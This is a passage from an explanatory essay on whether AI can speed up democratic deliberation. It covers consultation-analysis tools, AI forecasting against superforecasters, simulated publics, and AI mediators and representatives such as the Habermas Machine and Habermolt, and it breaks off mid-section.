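The British government has built a tool called Consult, which reads the public's answers to a consultation, finds the main themes and sorts each answer under them. Officials first used it on a live consultation in Scotland about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. According to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025), they checked its work by going through all of the roughly 2,000 responses by hand. Because of this check, the test could show only that the tool might save time later.

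A larger trial used responses to a review of the water industry, which recommended abolishing Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool's themes matched those of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. The experts' low agreement suggests that even deciding what a response is about takes some judgment.

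The UK government runs about 500 consultations a year and estimates that Consult could save officials around 75,000 days of analysis, worth £20 million. That looks like an upper limit, because PublicTechnology reports that officials now spend 75,000 days in total on this analysis. Somebody will still have to check the tool's work, as the experts did for the water review.

Staff days are also different from calendar days. The government's figures come to 150 staff days per consultation. Suppose a consultation is open for twelve weeks, as the kidney one was, and five officials then share the analysis. They need 30 working days, or six weeks, so the whole process takes 18 weeks. If AI did the analysis instantly, the process would take twelve weeks. That would save all of the officials' time, but the public would wait only a third less for an answer, and a minister would still have to decide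 what to do. The government could get part of the same gain by assigning more officials. The department responsible for Consult claims that the tool "helped to speed up" the decision on Ofwat, but this is the department's account of its own tool and not a measurement.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved an AI lawmaking system that would connect legislation with court rulings and public services, track how laws affect people and regularly suggest changes. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* said the system would speed up the legislative process "by up to 70 percent", including research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. A month later, UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) said the system was expected to shorten the process "from months to weeks", and that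 human legislators would still approve and issue every law.

The 70% could mean that lawmaking takes 70% less time, which would cut a ten-month process to three months, or that it goes 70% faster, which would cut it to just under six. By Amdahl's law, three months is possible only if the steps that depend on people take less than 30% of the original time. The Emirates may manage this more easily than most countries, since its rulers and ministers can pass a law without an elected parliament.

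This is still a plan. In January 2026, *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, described the system as still in development. In November, Al Hammadi, a minister and the cabinet's secretary-general, called 70% a target and hoped to make the system available in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). Specialists would review its drafts. The cabinet did start using 32 AI assistants in September to analyse policies and give recommendations, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026), but it is not yet clear how much sooner ministers now reach decisions.

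The Emirates has also kept a slower way of learning, a "legislation lab" where companies can try new technologies that existing law blocks or doesn't cover. Self-driving vehicles went through trials there and now operate commercially, while the government is still preparing the cabinet decision that will regulate them.

### Many deliberations at once

Amdahl's law limits how fast one deliberation can go, but a country can hold many at the same time. Suppose 50 million adults each give ten hours a year to public decisions, for a total of 500 million hours. A citizens' assembly of 100 people who meet for 40 hours uses 4,000 hours, so the country could staff 125,000 assemblies a year, and each adult would serve once every four years.

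Citizens have far more time than deliberation would need. If 100 options arrive in a year and ten assemblies consider each, the 1,000 assemblies would take less than five minutes a year of the average adult's time. Expert witnesses and trained facilitators would run out long before citizens did, but AI could help by briefing members, answering their questions and writing up their decisions. This seems to me the best reason to think deliberation could keep up with a large rise in the number of options.

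Such a system raises throughput, and it shortens latency for any option that would otherwise have waited in a queue, but it does not shorten the time a single assembly needs. If members meet for eight hours every Saturday, 40 hours of deliberation take five weeks, whether one assembly is meeting or a thousand are. An option that becomes irreversible within two weeks will do so before any of them finishes.

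A country could try to save time by giving different questions to different assemblies, but the more the questions depend on one another, the less time this saves. For a drug that slows ageing, one assembly might consider pensions while another considers who gets the drug first. The cost of pensions depends on who gets the drug, so the assemblies would have to exchange their answers and then reconsider them.

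There is also only one parliament. If it sits for 150 days a year and receives 100 recommendations, it can spend at most an average of a day and a half on each. It could let assemblies make binding decisions on smaller matters, but it would first have to decide which matters to delegate.

The public then has to accept the results. With ten assemblies per option, only 1,000 people out of about 50 million take part in each decision. Even if all 125,000 assemblies were in use, any one option would involve only one adult in 400. This matters because, in the kidney reform, Robinson saw people change their minds by taking part. Someone who wasn't there has heard none of the arguments and may find the decision as strange as the members would have found it on their first morning.

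People accept jury verdicts and laws they had no hand in, but a jury applies rules that existed before the trial, and voters can remove a government whose laws they dislike. A panel chosen by lot that permits a new way of having children has neither advantage. It could publish its reasons and have a second panel check them, but this takes more time, and opponents might still object that they weren't consulted.

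### Making the human part smaller

The share of deliberation limited by human time can change. People spend some of their time in a deliberation finding their way through documents, pursuing unworkable ideas and waiting for the next meeting.

The kidney reform contains examples of all of these. OPTN explained its 2012 proposal in two videos totalling 28 minutes. An AI assistant could have told each patient in a few minutes how the new rules would treat someone of their age and health, and answered questions. The committee took up age matching in 2009 and learned of the legal problem in August 2011, so an early warning from a competent AI lawyer might have saved the committee up to two years. The forums in Dallas and St Louis were almost two years apart, and members with better preparation and paid time off could have met sooner. People would still have made all the judgments they made without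 these changes.

Better briefing has a risk, though, because whoever prepares it chooses what to include. In the years of debate that Robinson studied, the documents hardly mentioned geography, although patients in one part of the country could be many times more likely to get an organ than similar patients elsewhere. An AI system that summarised those documents faithfully would have left geography out too, whereas a patient who had moved between states might have noticed the difference.

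Time can also expose mistakes that nobody is looking for. Six months passed between the publication of the age-matching idea and the legal objection to it. If the committee had allowed only three, it might have adopted a rule that a court then struck down. AI could probably have caught that mistake, since the law already existed, but it is less likely to anticipate an objection that depends on experiences nobody has written about.

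Dropping a whole step saves more time, and the case for it is stronger than it may seem because delay harms people. OPTN estimated that patients lost 8,380 years of life for each year without the new rules. If AI had cut the reform from eleven years to three and a half, and people had arrived at the same rules, patients would have gained about 63,000 years of life. The estimate comes from a simulation and may be too high, but even a quarter of it would be a large loss to slow meetings.

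If the committee had skipped the Dallas forum and adopted its plan to maximise years of life, the decision might have looked excellent by that measure. People in their fifties would have lost about half of their share of kidneys, and the committee would not have had to hear from them. An AI system might have predicted Grawe's objection, and perhaps worded it better than he did. But the committee could have set aside a written prediction more easily than a man in kidney failure standing at the front of the room.

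## Analysis and forecasting as substitutes for slow experience

In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which sperm fertilises an egg in a laboratory dish. Parliament didn't pass a full law on IVF and embryo research until 1990. By then thousands of IVF children were growing up, and it had become hard to argue that the technique would generally produce unhealthy ones. That worry had faded mostly because people waited to see how the children fared, and debate had done little to remove it.

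Accurate prediction could replace some of the time people spend living with results, which faster reading and drafting do not shorten. The review of the new kidney rules, for example, relied on nearly four years of data. If a trustworthy forecaster had told Parliament in 1978 how the children would turn out, it might have acted sooner.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on the questions researchers have tested. But most of those questions are about familiar kinds of events over the next few months, while a country deciding about an ageing drug needs to know what would happen over decades in a situation that has never occurred.

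### How an AI forecaster works

Someone first has to turn a worry into a question with a checkable answer. "Will an ageing drug ruin the pension system?" is too vague to score, but it could be narrowed to "Will the state pension fund pay out more than it takes in during 2036?" Anyone will be able to look up that answer, though the narrower question leaves out most of what people fear. AI can help with this step. In the California example from Elicit, the system words the question in several precise ways and checks with the user before it forecasts.

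Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how Cassi, a British start-up, makes forecasts. Its software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for evidence, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final number.

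Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs simple bots to compare language models. Each bot searches the news and gives a model about 30 lines of instructions. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. It also has to give extra weight to the status quo because, according to the instructions, "the world changes slowly most of the time".

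Each of these bots makes five forecasts and combines them. A common way to combine yes-or-no forecasts is to take the median, which limits the effect of one unusual run. If five runs give 8%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 40%, the median is 11% while the average is 16%. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots also adjust their forecasts afterwards. For example, if events a bot rated 90% likely have happened only 80% of the time, its maker can lower such forecasts. Winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, and the other bots used one.

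### Two forecasts for one decision

A country deciding whether to license the ageing drug for healthy people over sixty needs to forecast at least the chance of a pension deficit with the licence and the chance without it. These are *conditional forecasts*, probabilities of one thing given another. If the chance were 28% with the licence and 42% without it, a minister might conclude that the drug is good for pensions, perhaps because healthy people retire later.

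That conclusion could be completely wrong. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the chances of a deficit are as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Economy | Chance of a deficit without the licence | Chance of a deficit with the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 20% |
| Weak | 50% | 60% |

The licence raises the chance of a deficit from 10% to 20% in a strong economy and from 50% to 60% in a weak one. Suppose the two economies are equally likely, and the government would grant the licence 80% of the time in a strong economy and 20% of the time in a weak one. Because most licences would be granted in a strong economy, the chance of a deficit given a licence is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. Without a licence it is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%. Both forecasts are accurate, but a minister who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the licence makes a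 deficit less likely.

The remedy is to forecast each economy separately and then weight the two equally whether or not there is a licence. This gives 40% with the licence and 30% without, which is the comparison the minister needed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that a real decision may involve ten such factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. The method still fails if somebody leaves out a factor that matters. At least one company already tries something like it, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

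AI may also handle conditional questions poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before the blog post and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best humans. Cassi disagreed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that the company is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, but these are the company's claims about its own product.

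The institute is building a better test with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players develop civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what the decision caused, which they can't do with a real country.

### How well AI forecasts now

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records at predicting events. It generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. It takes others from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chances of particular events. The market questions are probably the harder test of judgment, because they often concern one-off events that a system can't predict just by extending a trend.

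By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and Cassi's had become the first to rank above their median forecast on market questions. A test found no significant difference in overall accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41), but this does not show that they were equally accurate. The superforecasters had also last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

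Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) noted that four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard in March, but three had dropped below them by April as more questions resolved. It also calculated that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. The July results have superseded that figure, but the warning about early leads still applies. The company's *Not So Fast*, written after the July results, argues that an AI that anchors its forecasts to market prices will change them whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news.

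Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its bots and professional forecasters answer the same new questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The questions all resolved between January and May, and included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost in April. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

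Metaculus then compared the Pros as a team with the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(*b*/*p*),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie and a negative score means that the Pros did better. The last column below converts each season's average into an example: if the Pros had given 80% to the right answer, what would the bots have given?

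| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' forecast when the Pros give 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the organiser's own account. The remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Individually, though, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse. According to Metaculus, the bots beat the Pros in the spring on questions with numerical answers and lost on the other types, but there were too few questions of each type to be confident about this.

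On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Metaculus gives entrants a new batch of topical questions each week, and a season lasts about four months. In the season the AI won, one question was whether a hantavirus outbreak linked to the ship MV Hondius would affect at least five people who had not been passengers.

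The Cup shows less than the Pro tournaments about how AI compares with the best humans, since anyone can enter. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a blog post by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares results like these to exhibition matches. Still, the forecaster changed his mind within a year about whether AI could compete with skilled humans. He writes that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

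A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch, one of the new companies, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. That speed matters for deliberation because a citizens' panel could ask for a new forecast every time someone proposed changing the plan.

### Options with no precedent

Forecasters can predict Tesla's quarterly deliveries by starting from past figures and adjusting them. They have no such record of how often giving an anti-ageing drug to a country's healthy citizens goes well, because no country has done it.

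The best reply is that most elements of a new option have precedents. Life expectancy has risen before, governments have raised pension ages, health services have rationed expensive drugs, and millions of healthy people have taken statins for decades. An AI system can look up the history of each in far more detail than a committee could. Telling the Future describes this as AI's main advantage. People often rely on intuition because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can base almost every part of its forecast on past cases.

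This is a good reply for questions such as how many pensioners would take the drug if it were free. It is weaker when a conclusion depends on many assumptions. If a pension forecast needs six assumptions to be right, and each independently has a 90% chance, all six will be right only about 53% of the time. The factors they describe may also interact in new ways. People who raised pension ages in the past expected to become frail, and they might vote differently if they no longer expected that.

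Forecasts of AI progress are probably the closest available test, since the field keeps producing things without precedent. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved maths problems, that year. The usual method of starting from history and adjusting slightly may not work well in this field. This is worrying because Metaculus instructs bots to favour the status quo in much the same way. Bots that do so can win tournaments about petrol prices but could fail on the options that most need deliberation.

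Some experts attribute these failures to one large mistake. Since advances in AI tend to come together, forecasters who underestimated one would underestimate the rest, and they may do better from now on. But researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute also described how an AI told to assume fast progress raises its estimates on every AI question without really working out what would follow. Forecasting a new option requires imagining an unfamiliar world and working out its consequences, which the AI did not really do.

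### Ten-year forecasts

A four-month tournament provides little evidence of how well AI can forecast the 2040s. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgment is still better for forecasts spanning years, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously. Building a track record on ten-year questions takes at least ten years, and by then developers will have replaced the system several times.

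Researchers could get around this by testing a system on the past. They would train it only on material written before, say, 2005, then ask it to predict the following years. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of test the dream experiment for long-term forecasting. Companies already re-run their bots on past questions using snapshots of older data. This lets the bots learn from mistakes in a way people can't, since people can't forget how past events, such as elections, turned out.

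A good result in such a test would be much better evidence than extrapolating from four-month questions. But it would be hard to obtain, because a single later document left in the training material could reveal the answers. There is also only one past to test on, so if developers keep adjusting their systems until they predict 2005 to 2025 well, the systems may have learned the peculiarities of those years.

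A society can also check a long forecast before it comes due. A forecast that 30% of people over sixty will be taking the drug by 2036 might imply that 5% will be taking it by 2028. A country could then license the drug on condition that it reviews the decision when the 2028 figures arrive. This shortens latency without requiring blind trust in the forecast. Early checks don't work for harms that give no early sign, such as a side effect that appears only after twenty years of use.

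Some things may also be unpredictable for any forecaster. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow quickly. Nobody knows how far ahead that limit is for politics or social habits, or how much it varies between questions.

### When people act on a forecast

People act on forecasts, and their actions can make the forecasts wrong. This effect already matters outside forecasting tournaments. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that customers use Mantic's forecasts when making trading decisions and that the company has worked for the British government.

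Suppose a pension fund has a 60% chance of running short if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it raises the pension age. The government will raise the age only if the official forecast is above 50%. No published forecast can then be correct, because a forecast above 50% makes the true chance 10%, and a forecast of 50% or less makes it 60%.

Conditional forecasts solve this. The forecaster can publish both "60% if the pension age stays the same" and "10% if it rises", and neither becomes false when the government acts on it. Forecasts meant to inform a decision should be conditional anyway. But people will only ever see how one of the two turned out. If the government raises the age and the fund stays healthy, critics can say that the fund was never in danger, and nobody can check. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the options governments reject and still keep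 an excellent record.

### Knowing what people will come to think

Even perfect forecasts of events would not replace everything that experience teaches. A country considering the ageing drug might ask how many people will still be working at 90, whether most citizens in 2070 will be glad that their parents' generation allowed the drug, and whether they would be right to be glad. Researchers can eventually score forecasts on the first two questions against employment surveys and opinion polls, but no survey will show whether the gladness was justified.

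In 1978, a good forecaster could perhaps have predicted that IVF would produce healthy children, and a better one that most people would come to find it ordinary. With both predictions, Parliament would still have had to decide what moral obligations people have to embryos. Today's public approval of IVF doesn't prove its remaining opponents wrong.

On a standard view of rational choice, a person decides by considering how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this can fail for experiences such as having a first child. People can't know what being a parent is like for them until they are parents, so they can't tell how much they would value it. Having the child may also change what they care about, and then it is unclear whether they should choose by their current preferences or their later ones.

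Several philosophers think people can get the missing information in other ways. Elizabeth Harman replied that someone who has never had a child can learn from parents whether having one is likely to be good. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued similarly that people can have good evidence about the value of an experience without knowing what it feels like. Richard Pettigrew argued that decision theory can treat the value as uncertain. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood is worth +10 to them and a 30% chance that it is worth −10 can give it an expected value of +4 and compare that with the alternative.

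These replies seem right for parenthood, because there are billions of parents to learn from. Paul objects that someone who chose only by statistics about other people would be setting aside their own view of their own life. A forecaster that predicted each user's later satisfaction very accurately would make her objection more pressing, because users would find the statistics almost impossible to ignore.

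Most of the evidence that the replies depend on doesn't exist for a new option. Nobody has lived to 150, so nobody can say what it is like to be in good health at 130 or to remember a childhood 140 years ago. An AI could extrapolate from healthy people of 100, but they have spent their lives expecting to die before 150. Better evidence would come from the first people to take the drug, and society would have to wait for them to grow old. Forecasting can replace experience that resembles what people have already lived through, but it has much less evidence to draw on when an option offers a kind of life that nobody has had.

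More forecasting doesn't solve the separate problem of people's values changing. Suppose a reliable forecast shows that 85% of people in 2070 will be glad of the drug if it is allowed, and that 85% will be glad of the ban if it is banned. Both could easily be true, since people tend to become attached to the lives they have. The forecasts then give no reason to choose either option. Harman similarly argued in a 2009 paper that parents may reasonably be glad of a past choice because they love the child it gave them, but that someone facing the same choice can't use that future gladness as a reason to make it. This bears on Wei Dai's worry about values that people formed in narrow circumstances. A society could change its values to fit whatever it adopted and then approve of the result.

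### Simulated publics

Officials may also be tempted to have AI predict the public's verdict. The usual method is to give a language model a description of a person, such as a 58-year-old nurse from a small town who votes conservative, and ask it to answer a survey question as that person would. Researchers repeat this for thousands of descriptions and treat the answers as a poll. AI could simulate public comments on a draft rule in minutes, whereas the real public had twelve weeks to comment on the kidney reform.

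Simulated social research has had mixed results so far. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of attitudes to labour policy in South Korea in which simulated answers reproduced the differences between demographic and political groups reasonably well, but exaggerated the influence of ideology on polarised issues. In another study it describes, AI systems designed and ran simulated social experiments on subjects such as negotiation with reasonable success, but the effects they found were systematically too large.

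Both errors could mislead a committee. If a simulation exaggerates ideology, it makes compromise look harder than it is. If it exaggerates effects, a small concession to older patients might seem to win over most opponents when it would win over only a few.

Researchers can check a simulation of an ordinary poll question against real people's answers, but they can't do that for life under a policy that no country has tried. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out that the usual test of a forecast compares it with what happened, and most policies a government considers are never adopted. Models also have little relevant material to learn from when an option is new. For example, their training data includes speculation by columnists and novelists about living to 150, but no first-hand accounts.

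Luo and colleagues, in their paper for a workshop in April 2026, set three preconditions for using large simulations of people in policy:

- Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Past discrimination shapes the data, so a simulation can turn old inequality into an official finding.
- Nobody should simulate a population without its participation. The people concerned should help choose the scenarios and what to measure, check the results against their own experience, and have a formal chance to contest how others interpret them.
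- Nobody should simulate without accountability. There should be a public record of who made each important choice, somebody independent of whoever ordered the simulation should validate it, and people it affects should have a way to challenge it.

These conditions would use up much of the time that a simulation saves. Recruiting patients to help design a simulated public may take nearly as long as asking patients what they think. But Luo and colleagues worry that a question about what a society owes its older members can come to look like a technical question about a model's output, and speed makes this problem worse. Legislators who can't examine the model have to defer to the people who built it, so the simulation replaces the judgment it was supposed to inform.

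The effort may be worthwhile if a country reuses the same simulation for many decisions. Simulations also need less trust when they are used only for exploratory and pilot studies. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* mentions researchers who consider them ready for that use, though not free of bias. The kidney committee could have tested its plan on a simulated public before the Dallas forum and brought a better one. It would still have needed the forum, because nobody could have known beforehand which objections the simulation had missed.

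Public opinion can also change abruptly for reasons that earlier surveys don't capture. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, opposition to nuclear power rose steadily, and public sentiment took more than forty years to recover. Luo and colleagues use this to warn that one visible failure could discredit policy simulations for a long time. Such changes are also hard for the simulations to predict. A model trained on everything Americans had written about nuclear power by 1978 might have reproduced that year's polls very well and still predicted public opinion in 1985 poorly.

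## AI mediators and AI representatives in collective discussion

Officials could ask the public directly instead of using a simulation to guess its views, but a discussion takes longer as more people join it. If ten people speak for three minutes each, they need half an hour. A thousand people would need 50 hours, not counting any replies.

Two kinds of AI system might shorten collective discussion. An *AI mediator* drafts common positions for people who take part in the discussion themselves, which saves work for whoever runs the meeting. An *AI representative* states views and ranks proposals on behalf of a named person, so that person does not need to attend.

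### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, a political scientist, argued that democracies want three things that are hard to have together. Most institutions achieve two of the three. *Participation* means as many people as possible take part, *equality* means each person's voice counts the same, and *deliberation* means people think carefully about the issue and one another's arguments.

A general election has participation and equality, but many people vote without having thought much about the issues. An open online forum can have participation and deliberation, but organised groups and people with time to spare tend to dominate it. A citizens' assembly has equality and deliberation among its members but leaves out nearly everybody else. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Fishkin's method, the deliberative poll, asks a representative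 sample for its views, gives it balanced briefings and time to talk, and then asks again. These polls usually involve 200 to 500 people, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026).

The easiest way to decide faster is to give up participation, equality or deliberation. A government could hold a hundred online referendums a year if it accepted that people would vote on most of them without having heard an argument. AI mediation is more interesting because it might let many more people take part while preserving equality and deliberation.

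### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. The researchers built it from Chinchilla, a language model that was already old when they published. Groups of up to five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

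1. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model read the opinions and wrote many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software used these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election, and the group saw the statements that did best.
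5. People ranked the statements themselves, which produced a real winner.
6. Each person wrote a private critique of the winner. The machine used the critiques to write new statements, and people ranked those too. Finally they chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule in the simulated election matters because a language model often writes several versions of the same statement. Suppose three members of a group of five want a lower voting age and two don't. The model writes three similar statements in favour and one against. If each supporter likes a different version best, the statement against wins on first choices with two votes, even though all three supporters prefer any of the other statements. The Habermas Machine uses a rule that avoids this. One such rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Each statement in favour beats the one against by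 three votes to two, so one of them wins.

A round on one question took about 15 minutes. Participants saw only the statements that the machine made from their answers, not each other's answers. Human mediators sometimes work this way, going back and forth between people in separate rooms.

### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, choosing one member of each group at random to mediate. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts because the human mediators did not receive critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly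 the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Because people may like a text more after working on it, the researchers ran another 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. People still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

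The critiques also gave minority views more weight. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and statement on a scale of weight from 0 (the majority's position) to 1 (the minority's position). Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because people in the minority had more to object to in the first draft.

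Even so, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Sharoff (2026) draws attention to this tendency in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*. A minority can shrink even when a statement represents its views generously.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a split of 80% to 20% counts as 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, as if four people in every hundred had switched to the larger side. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

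In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not rise. So having someone draft a common position made a difference beyond letting people read one another's views. The drafter may not have to be an AI, because agreement rose by a similar amount in the rounds where a human mediator had written the better statement.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Small groups discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

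The assembly covered nine divisive questions in three hours, which is very fast, but it left out the stages in which members normally gather facts and question experts. The machine also could not check whether what people wrote was true. British adults already know a lot about Brexit, whereas an assembly on the ageing drug would have to spend most of its time finding out what the drug does. The 15-minute figure is therefore better evidence of how quickly people can look for agreement on a familiar subject than of how quickly they can settle a new one.

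### A thousand people at a hundred tables

In 2026, Tessler and colleagues asked how the machine might work for much larger groups. Current models can read a thousand opinions at once, but at 65 words each, a person would need over four hours to read them and check that the machine had summarised them faithfully and not made some up. Seeking wide approval might also produce a short, bland statement. Minorities could fare worse too. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions.

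The 2026 paper proposes building agreement in stages. A thousand residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and an AI mediator helps each table find a common statement. It then looks for agreement among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Anyone can check a stage in a few minutes by reading about ten short statements.

The time needed grows very slowly with the number of people. If each stage takes 15 minutes, a thousand people need 45 minutes, ten thousand need an hour and a million need an hour and a half. If a million people instead spoke one after another for three minutes each, they would need nearly six years without a break.

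These figures don't account for who criticises and ranks the drafts at the upper stages. If all thousand residents do it, the machine again has to process a thousand critiques. If each table sends one delegate, the other 900 people have no further part after the first 15 minutes.

Views can also get lost between stages. If the majority decided every stage, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000, could determine the result. If 100 people shared an unusual concern but sat one to a table, every table might leave it out. The Habermas Machine looks for compromise, which should make such extreme results less likely, but a small bias against minorities at one stage would recur at the next.

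Tessler and colleagues present the method as promising but in need of testing. They don't know whether people would take part honestly if the outcome had real consequences. The machine relies on people writing what they think, and someone who learned how it works might exaggerate to move the statement toward their own view.

Organisers already use simpler tools with real groups. The online platform Pol.is groups people by how they vote on one another's short statements. Stanford's deliberation platform has an automated moderator, and participants rated the discussions it led about as highly as those led by humans. Neither tool drafts a common text as the Habermas Machine does. Researchers have also had early success with a similar drafting tool for Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

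Some people may not want to take part in a deliberation that AI helps to run. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to join one, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea, though, without having seen what such a system produces.

### A faster mediator and equally slow participants

An AI mediator can draft in seconds, but participants still need the same amount of time to read and write. Suppose a human mediator needs five minutes for each of two drafts and the participants need 15 minutes to read and write. A round then takes 25 minutes with a human mediator and 15 with an AI, which is about 1.7 times faster. A better AI could not shorten the round further, because the remaining 15 minutes depend on the participants.

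*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion goes on. If 100 options a year each took 40 hours of discussion, a person who wanted a say in all of them would need 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. A country can divide the work among many citizens' assemblies, but then most people take no part in most decisions.

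Low and colleagues therefore built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part on behalf of their users. An agent first interviews its user in a chat, one question at a time. It saves what it learns about the user's values in a text file called its memory, which the user can read and edit.

After that the agent can work alone. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets, and joins those for which its memory seems to hold enough information. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name. It can also read everyone else's opinions and propose a common statement. Then it ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit the user's values, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the agents' rankings.

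Discussions have no rounds and no fixed end. When an agent proposes a new statement, the software puts it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents next review it, and recalculates the winner. Users can change anything their agent has written. Once a week, each user gets an email about the recent action that another AI model picked as most likely to misrepresent them.

By the time of the paper, in May 2026, the site's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations, or about 15 opinions per agent. A person who spent 15 minutes on each discussion would have needed almost four hours to take part in 15 of them.

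### Whether the agents speak for their users

Low and colleagues first checked whether the agents' opinions differed as much as people's would. They turned each opinion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of every pair in the same deliberation. A similarity of 1 would mean that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

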